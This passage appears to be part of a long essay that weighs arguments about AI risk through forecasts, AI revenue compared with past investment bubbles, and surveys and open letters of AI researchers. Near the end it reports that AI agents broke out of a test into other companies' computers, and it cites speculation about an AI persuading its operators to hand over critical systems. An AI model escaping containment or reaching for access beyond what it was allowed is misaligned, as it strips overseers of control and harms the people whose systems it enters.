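Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked the early predictions of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario they co-wrote. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario was too fast, but its error was far smaller than that of Ehrlich's forecast of famine deaths, which was wrong by a factor of around a hundred.

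AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved repeatedly. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from METR's chart. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

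The big change in forecasts came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

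METR's assessment was Lifland and colleagues' biggest single reason. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an effect that large by November at under 4 percent. A mismatch this large could mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues look for the fault in the model, but the measurement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. If AI causes 80 percent of the extra speed, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would imply that AI is speeding up progress only about 1.3 times.

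Their forecast also relies on extending several other trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated and the speed-up that its staff report. Most of these gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is less impressive because the methods draw so heavily on one company's account of itself.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts). It asked them when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

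The AI Futures Project's milestone requires AI to beat the top experts, which is, if anything, harder, so the real disagreement is wider than twenty years. Some of it may be due to timing, because the panel answered in April and May, before the summer's many mathematical results and METR's assessment. "Every occupation" is also a demanding standard, since one profession that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is only modest evidence of skill at forecasting 2050.

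Cautious forecasters have also been wrong. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, and by November the horizon was about a working week, near the top of her range. AI 2027 overestimated progress for 2025 and Cotra underestimated it for 2026, so these errors give no simple rule for correcting the next forecast.

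The AI Futures Project's prediction will be easy to check. It will have failed if no AI company has a superhuman AI researcher by January 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed development. That would discredit the predicted date and perhaps the method behind it, but it would not show that such a system is decades away.

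## What revenue and investment show

Forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that spending on computers will continue, as it has so far. Defenders of the warnings about AI risk point to revenue as proof that AI is more than a fad. Some skeptics see a bubble in the same figures and expect the warnings to lose credibility when it bursts.

Demand for a technology, the returns to its investors and the danger it poses are separate matters. History is most useful for understanding the first two, because more than once customers have eagerly paid for a technology that worked while its investors lost much of their money.

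### The railway mania

Early Victorian Britain badly needed better transport, since carrying coal a dozen miles by road could double its price. Railways solved this problem, and by 1845 they were earning £6 million a year, more than 1 percent of the national economy. Average dividends rose from 4.7 percent of invested capital in 1843 to 7.0 percent in 1847, so anyone who checked would have found a real business.

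In *Democratising Speculation*, a chapter of their history of financial bubbles, Quinn and Turner (2020) found that railway shares more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845. By then promoters had submitted 562 new schemes to Parliament. In 1847 investors put about £44 million into railways, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters all owned railway shares.

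Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculated how much customers would have had to pay to make the railway investment worthwhile. Investors were implicitly expecting revenue of £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852. That was ten times the 1845 figure, more than a tenth of the economy, and as much as the British paid in taxes. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million, two and a half times the 1845 figure. Most business owners would be delighted with that growth over seven years, but railway shareholders had paid for a tenfold rise. In 1849 Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, which had originally cost £50 and once reached £120, were down to £20.

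Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, report that railway passenger numbers grew by 180 percent during the 1840s. But the length of track grew by 205 percent, and receipts from passengers by only 109 percent. Many new lines ran through thinly populated country or duplicated older routes. The share of stretches between stations for which passengers had no alternative fell from 67 percent in 1843 to 29 percent in 1850, and fares fell too. By the end of 1850, dividends were down to 2.7 percent and share prices were 66 percent below their peak.

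Campbell and Turner think the directors had good reason to build. If an established company had refused to expand, its rivals would have built the lines and taken its traffic. Shareholders as a group might still have done better if no company had built.

Railway share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, but dividends kept rising until 1847 because most of the competing lines had not opened yet. The profits investors could see came from the old network and were a poor guide to what the new one would earn.

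The enthusiasts were right about railway technology. By 1905 British railways were earning £109 million a year, far more than investors in the 1840s had counted on. Odlyzko told the economist Tim Harford, for *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), that a smaller mania in the 1830s had rewarded investors who held on through the crash. Odlyzko thinks that success misled investors in the 1840s, who had already seen one set of doubters proved wrong.

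### Unused fibre and borrowed customers

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies looked like the safe way to invest in the internet. Many young online retailers had never made money, but the telecoms had "real profits", as La Monica (2001) recalled in *Telecom turmoil* after the crash. By then Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of network equipment, had reported huge losses.

Telecom companies had built for traffic that never came because they relied on the false claim that it doubled every three or four months. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares supply with demand from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry a hundred times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

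Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion on fibre networks in two years and that only 5 percent of the fibre was in use. The carriers objected that unlit fibre shouldn't count as supply. They had a point, since a company already digging up a street will lay spare strands for later. Prices are better evidence of a glut. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by June 2001.

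According to Odlyzko, total revenue from telecommunications services kept rising during the crash, and the collapse came among the suppliers, whose sales had depended on a burst of construction.

Equipment makers had also financed some of those sales themselves, by lending young telecom companies the money to buy equipment. Lucent extended $8.1 billion of such credit, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. The loans produced sales immediately and losses later. When its customer Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, it owed Lucent $700 million, Treasury & Risk (2001) reported. Lucent had set aside $340 million that year for losses on all its customer loans.

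Other companies bought from one another. If two carriers sell each other $100 million of network capacity, each can report $100 million of sales even though no outsider has paid either of them. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, came to rely on such deals. According to *In the Matter of Global Crossing Ltd* (2005), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, these deals made up 66 percent of the company's capacity sales in the first quarter of 2001 and 91 percent in the second. Without them, its preferred measure of earnings for the second quarter would have been a loss of $43 million instead of a profit of $472 million. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

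The SEC faulted Global Crossing for telling investors too little about deals that did take place. The SEC (2004) made a more serious accusation against another carrier, Qwest, alleging that it had fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue, some of it from similar swaps, which employees likened to heroin. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges.

### A trillion dollars by 2015

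Railways and telecoms had real customers, whatever their investors expected, but the large sums in nanotechnology were forecasts. For years, business plans and grant applications predicted a market of $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* attributes the figure to a workshop report from 2000 by the National Science Foundation, the American research funder. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* traces the figure's spread to a report the foundation published in March 2001.

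Wastewater Digest's *Nanotechnology may aid environment* reported that Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, included all computer chips, half of all pharmaceuticals and half of all chemical catalysts in this market. Later forecasters counted in a similar way and reached nearly $3 trillion. One of them, the consultancy Cientifica, explained that if a $100 dose of a drug contained 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, the total included the whole $100, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Another firm's method would have counted the full price of a car if one component contained nanoparticles.

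The National Research Council examined one such estimate, which put nanotechnology revenue at $158 billion in 2004. Less than $13 billion of that came from new nanotechnology, and the rest from established products with very small features, such as microchips and strong alloys. The council could not verify the basis for the figures. Forecasts for 2015 depended so much on the definition of nanotechnology that one rival report predicted sales of $26 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology*.

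Much of the trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecast for 2015 could have come true without any new invention, because manufacturers were going to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips that year anyway. The forecast counted sales of products such as drugs and computer chips and included nothing for Drexler's assemblers, so it wasn't evidence that assemblers were coming. Nanowerk pointed out that the market reports left out atom-by-atom manufacturing because nobody could put a price on it.

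### AI companies' accounts at the end of 2026

The AI revenue that people cite most comes from products already sold, though AI companies also make grand forecasts. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. Over 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. Businesses sometimes waste that much, but it is unlikely that so many are paying it for something useless.

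Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter, from about 144 percent in the second, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing of 2 November. After an operating profit in the second quarter, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, it would take 13 years to bring in that much revenue.

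Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Xinhua reported that the company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres, and that its net profit was $65.3 billion. This revenue is a different kind of evidence from Anthropic's because Nvidia's customers are mostly companies building AI capacity. Its sales show how much they are investing, just as a rail maker's orders in 1847 would have shown how much railway companies were investing. Whether the AI investment pays off depends on how much those companies' own customers spend.

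Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, raising $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold (Anthropic, 2026). The price of $83 a share was above the expected range and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors were enthusiastic but still questioned the price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that people had earlier expected a valuation of $2 trillion, and that its rival OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion.

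### Five or six times as much by 2030

In October 2026 the economists Bernstein and Cummings argued in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that AI is in a bubble. They had calculated that the largest cloud-computing companies need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their AI spending. Callum Williams of *The Economist* then compared this with several other estimates, including his own. The estimates were close together: by 2030 companies will need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year from AI, five or six times a generous count of what they earn from it now.

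The agreement between the estimates suggests that no analyst has made a large arithmetic error. It is weaker support for their assumptions, because every analyst has to guess how long the equipment will last and what return investors will accept, and they could all guess wrong in the same direction. The estimates also give only the revenue that companies need, not how likely they are to get it. The railways offer a useful comparison for judging that likelihood.

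| | British railways, 1845 | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue at the time | £6 million | About $0.5 trillion |
| Annual revenue needed | £60 million by 1850–52 | $2.4–3.0 trillion by 2030 |
| Growth needed | 39–58% a year | 50–57% a year |
| Needed revenue as a share of the economy | Over 10% of Britain's | About 2% of the world's |
| Growth around that time | About 9% a year (ten largest railways) | Over 12-fold in a year (Anthropic) |
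| Result | £15 million in 1852 | Not yet known |

AI investors need about the same growth as railway investors did. But the railway investors needed growth to jump to several times its usual rate, while Anthropic is already growing faster than the AI industry needs to. Anthropic is the most favourable example, though, and its growth has slowed. The world economy can also spend $3 trillion on AI more easily than Britain could have spent a tenth of its income on trains.

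Bernstein and Cummings report that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, both more than twice what the taxi company Uber lost per dollar in 2016. Anthropic's figure is already out of date, since its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about three cents per dollar.

Their point about competition has held up better. The AI laboratories own little of the infrastructure they run on. Businesses have begun to cut their AI spending, and large firms such as AT&T are moving more of their work to open models, which anyone can download for free. The price of a given level of AI ability is falling rapidly, which is excellent for users but bad for the companies that sell it. If that price falls 13-fold in a year, a company offering nothing better has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue. Bandwidth sellers had the same problem in 2001,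 as did railway companies when rivals built lines beside theirs.

Innovators usually keep little of the value their inventions create. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and most of the rest went to consumers. At that rate, an AI industry that made $1 trillion in profit would have to create about $27 trillion of value.

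*Why the AI boom is different to the dot-com boom* (Streitfeld, *New York Times*, 2025) reports several of the arguments against a bubble. The most popular is that the companies paying for AI are rich. Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, said that they have business models and profits, unlike the internet companies that failed in 2000. This is a good reason to expect Google and Microsoft to survive a crash, but weak evidence that their AI spending will be profitable. People said the same about the telecoms, and railway dividends were at their highest just before they collapsed.

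The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz told Streitfeld that the clearest sign that there is no bubble is that everyone is talking about one. The railway mania is a counterexample. Many prominent critics, including *The Times* and *The Economist*, warned about it, and investors' spending on construction peaked two years after the warnings began.

A better argument is that AI companies are using the computing capacity they build. Most of the new fibre was unused in 2001, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 largely because it was renting extra computing power at high prices. A company does that when it has more customers than it can serve. Full data centres don't guarantee a profit, because sellers can still charge too little for a popular product, but they rule out the simplest kind of glut for now, in which capacity goes unused.

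Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not as soon as the spending requires. If he is right, AI investors could be repeating the railway investors' mistake, which was mainly about timing. They would also have less time to recover, because railway lines lasted for generations and an AI chip is out of date within a few years. The figures for 2026 are better than the railways' were in 1845, but they don't settle the investment claim.

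### When suppliers pay their customers

Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies that supply the AI industry with chips or computing power: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Deals like this have led people to compare AI with Lucent and Global Crossing.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but it has only got its own cash back, so in effect it has traded chips for shares. If the AI company prospers, the shares may prove an excellent price for the chips. If it fails, the chip maker loses both the value of its shares and a large customer. Until then, an outsider who looks only at sales will overestimate how much demand comes from people who use AI.

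Such a stake can also inflate the supplier's profit, because the supplier may record a gain whenever the AI company's valuation rises. Bernstein and Cummings warn that if cheaper models took the laboratories' business, the cloud companies would lose both demand for their computers and income from their stakes.

Even if all $26.0 billion came back to Nvidia as orders, it would be less than 6 percent of a year's sales at Nvidia's current rate. Other such deals, particularly with OpenAI, make the total higher, but circular money on this scale is far below the 91 percent at Global Crossing.

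It also inflates the suppliers' revenue rather than Anthropic's. The $17.0 billion came from Anthropic's own customers, although some of those are probably start-ups spending their investors' money. And the chips get used, whereas some of the capacity Global Crossing bought in its swaps would not be ready for a long time. Analysts at the bank J.P. Morgan advised some caution about the AI deals in October 2025 but thought they looked different from those of the dot-com era. That seems a fair judgement so far, but it would need revising if suppliers began to finance most of what they sell.

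### What a crash would change

Revenue and investment are not much help in judging the danger claim. Customers pay for AI because it does something they want, and they would pay for it whether or not a later version could escape human control. The market does favour safe systems to some extent, since a business will drop a model that deletes its files. But customers can only punish failures they have seen, so a catastrophe that happens once, after years of good service, would not affect sales beforehand.

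Money may still affect the danger indirectly, without making the technology itself more dangerous. The railway directors kept building because a company that stopped would have lost its traffic to the others. An AI company that wanted to slow down for safety would be in a similar position, and would also have commitments to meet, which in Anthropic's case total $895 billion. This makes it less likely that one company would hold back alone if the technology turned out to be dangerous.

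If AI shares collapse, whether the crash is evidence that the warnings were hype will depend on why the shares fell. In 2001 telecom shares crashed while internet traffic went on roughly doubling every year. If AI companies go bankrupt because competition has driven their prices down to cost, while people use AI more than ever, the crash will not be evidence against the capability claim or the danger claim that depends on it. If they go bankrupt because customers tried the systems and gave up on them, that would be evidence that AI can do less than its makers say, and it should lower estimates of the danger.

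A crash of either kind would probably delay stronger AI. Training it takes enormous computing power, which laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI need outside investors to pay for, while Google can fund its own AI work from advertising profits. The delay might be shorter than people expect. British railway investors felt crushed by 1850, yet spending on railway construction that year was still higher than in any year before 1845, because companies had already spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them made more sense than abandoning them. A bankrupt AI company's chips would also still work, and a buyer could get them cheaply.

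## Who is worried and how much their worry counts

Finally, defenders of the warnings cite the worry of the people who build AI, and often treat it as something no past scare shared.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's highest prize with Hinton. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the danger.

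On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. All of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at companies building the most advanced AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

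The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent could sign that, so the letter doesn't prove that insiders expect a catastrophe, though people often cite it as proof. The number of signatories is a minimum for how many workers are concerned. It doesn't show how common the concern is, because the companies employ many times more people than signed, and colleagues who disagreed had no letter of their own.

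Stronger statements came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei wrote in an essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in CP24, *Anthropic CEO calls for 'pacing the frontier' of AI race*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much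 stronger model to help build the next one.

### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys reach people who would not sign a letter. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series, and its latest survey with fully published results dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. They gave each person one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also collected results from earlier polls and from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

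| Respondents | Response rate | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | 15% | The same outcome, because people can't control AI | Median 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | 15% | The same outcome from any AI cause, within 100 years | Median 5% |
| 524 machine learning researchers, 2019 | 20% | An "extremely bad" long-run result, if AI outperforms people at everything | Median 2% |
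| 327 computational linguists, 2022 | 5% | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | None (recruited) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | None (recruited) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Newspapers reported the 2023 result as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That was imprecise, because the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. The tournament counted only extinction by 2100, which may partly explain its lower numbers.

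The answers in the second row of the table are inconsistent with those in the first. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median was twice as high. The doubling exaggerates the difference between the answers, since 47 percent of the researchers who got the general question gave at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent of those who got the question about control. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift moved the median from one round number to the next. Still, the estimates are rough impressions, because mentioning a cause can double the median.

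A more common complaint is that worried people were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives good reasons to doubt that this matters much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey, and the researchers paid people to take part so that indifferent people would answer too. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent.

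That result shows that the survey wasn't a poll of activists, but it also makes the answers weaker as expert testimony. Some of these people could not remember ever thinking about the subject. Their 5 percent estimate shows that AI researchers with no cause to promote don't find catastrophe absurd, but it isn't based on any analysis.

In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55 percent thought that people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35 percent chose slower and 39 percent chose faster. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured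 slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, the two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't measure a trend.

In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 12 percent or more and another quarter at 0.25 percent or less, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anybody might offer, such as an AI persuading its operators to hand over critical systems.

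The superforecasters have been too cautious in predicting AI progress, so their record is a weaker reason than usual to prefer their number. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. The specialists did somewhat better but still poorly, giving 8.6 percent. Underestimating how fast AI would progress doesn't prove that the superforecasters also underestimated its danger, but anyone who thought extinction unlikely by 2100 because strong AI was far away now has less reason to think so.

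### Researchers who are not worried

Some well-known researchers think the risk is negligible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of the risk. The list gives Christiano's figure as 46 percent, which includes outcomes that ruin the future but leave most people alive. AI Impacts gives his estimate of extinction as 10 to 20 percent.

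LeCun thinks the wish to dominate came from human evolution, and that a very intelligent machine need not have it. He expects engineers to give AI systems fixed objectives and guardrails, and to improve the systems through experience, as they did with jet engines. He has also long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has, and that dangerous machines are therefore a long way off.

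The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the last of these reasons, although proving theorems isn't the kind of understanding LeCun had in mind. His comparison with jet engines is the main point of disagreement. Engineers made jet travel safe by studying crashes, and the same approach can work for AI if its early failures are small enough to learn from. Hinton and Bengio fear that people might not get a second attempt with a system smarter than its makers.

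Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's main AI research team, said in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He later said that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction and that the people who feared it gave him only vague accounts. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a machine could outwit humanity yet be stupid enough to pursue a goal in a way its makers plainly never meant. People who fear AI reply that a system might understand what its makers meant and still not care.

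These critics have financial interests too. LeCun spent years at Meta and then started an AI company, and Ng invests in AI start-ups. Their arguments still deserve an answer, as do the arguments of people on the other side who own shares in Anthropic.

### The biologists who stopped

Scientists have worried about the dangers of their own work before. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* found four earlier cases. The oldest is the atomic bomb, which some of the physicists building it feared might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, reportedly said he would have stopped if the chance had come out above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later insisted that there had never been any chance. The 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023 is more than 16,000 times Compton's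 limit. But the physicists understood heat and nuclear reactions well enough to calculate an answer, while there is no agreed way to calculate the risk from AI.

Recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different organisms, is a closer parallel because the scientists were worried, lacked the theory to determine how dangerous it was, and turned out to be too pessimistic. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but colleagues persuaded him not to because bacteria that escaped might spread the virus's genes to people.

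In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked biologists everywhere to stop certain kinds of experiment, including those that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or DNA from tumour viruses. Many biologists thought this unnecessary, but they complied. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met at Asilomar in California, with a dozen journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume under strict rules and that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, then made the rules a condition of its grants.

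Over the following decades the feared epidemics didn't come. Researchers fed mice bacteria that carried virus DNA and found the mice stayed healthy, and the authorities relaxed the rules step by step. The work remained safe after most of the precautions had gone, so this was mainly a false alarm. In 2007 Berg said the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data at the time and had been sensible to be cautious. In 2015 he added that the committee members had privately thought there was probably little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero.

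The case shows that experts can sincerely raise an alarm about their own field, make some sacrifice to do so, and still be wrong. A skeptic could fairly ask why AI should be different.

Biologists and AI researchers have learned different things since their warnings. Biologists could test their fear in small experiments on mice and microbes, and within about five years the results were reassuring. In the more than three years since the extinction statement, AI systems have become far more capable, as the worried people expected. No experiment on today's systems can show that a superhuman one would be safe.

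The possible harm is also larger. Berg's committee was worried about new infections and cancers, which could have killed a great many people, while the signatories of 2023 were worried about human extinction. A larger possible harm justifies more caution at a given probability, but it doesn't make the harm more likely. The two groups also differ on probability. The biologists' private view was "little or no risk", while half of the AI researchers put the probability at 5 percent or more.

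The biologists stopped their work, and this difference from the AI case favours the skeptics. In March 2023 Bengio, Elon Musk and many others asked AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months, and none of the leading laboratories did. OpenAI did halt its model training for a time in July 2026, after its AI agents broke out of a test and into other companies' computers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said he had felt this security breach "viscerally". The halt was a response to one incident, and training resumed.

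When people warn that a product may kill everyone but keep building it, others may suspect that they don't quite believe the warning. Company leaders answer that if they stopped alone, less careful rivals would overtake them. This is a real problem, which the biologists mostly escaped because few of them had investors and one public agency paid for much of their work. But an insincere leader would give the same answer, so the company leaders' conduct is weaker evidence of danger than a halt would have been.

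The biologists' caution also delayed their research very little. Their moratorium lasted about seven months, and by 1978 scientists were making human insulin in bacteria. Amodei proposed a shorter wait, though companies would have to repeat it with each much stronger model.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) thinks that the warnings work as advertising, whether or not the speakers intend it. Companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could kill everyone sounds that powerful. He points out that prominent people gave much the same warnings in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He also accepts that the risks may be real.

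His essay describes AI as deeply unpopular, which is a problem for this theory. He says companies have to persuade people to let AI into their lives, which is why their television commercials show it organising book clubs and helping children write letters. Telling the same people that AI may kill them seems a poor way to persuade them. The warnings might still impress investors, who care more about how powerful AI is than how appealing it seems. But investors also know that frightened voters elect politicians who regulate the industry.

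Companies that stoked fear of a product in the past usually targeted someone else's. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, helped to stage public electrocutions of dogs with the alternating current of his rival George Westinghouse, while insisting that his own system was safe. This suggests judging a company's warning by whether it is likely to hurt or help that company's business. Amodei has warned about both Anthropic's AI and other companies' AI. Willison noted that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on rivals that train their models on the output of other companies' models, though it said that it had never sought a ban on open models. Open models are taking some of Anthropic's customers, so its warnings about other people's AI deserve more suspicion than its warnings about its own.

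According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Compulsory audits and outside testing cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue and could put a small one out of business. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. That adds to the suspicion, because outsiders can't easily tell whether competitors who agree to slow down together are frightened or forming a cartel.

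The details of a proposal help to show whether it serves the company making it. A rule that lets a government stop Anthropic's next training run hurts Anthropic, while a licence that every start-up must buy helps it. Amodei's plan contains elements of both kinds. But even a self-serving rule can address a real danger. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, switched to supporting international limits on them in the late 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes, and CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for legislators to read proposals closely, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

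The worry is also much older than today's AI companies. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, supposed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a similar warning in 1960. The worry could still be mistaken, but these companies can't have invented it as marketing.

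People with less to gain also share the worry today. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median estimate of at least 5 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, so company pay doesn't explain the estimate. Some former staff of AI companies risked money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

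### Insiders as forecasters

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) says he thinks that Coxon and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger mean what they say, but that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at a risk above 10 percent, and Ball suspects that he had no real basis for the number. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's July incident, which anyone could have read about. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues more broadly that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand.

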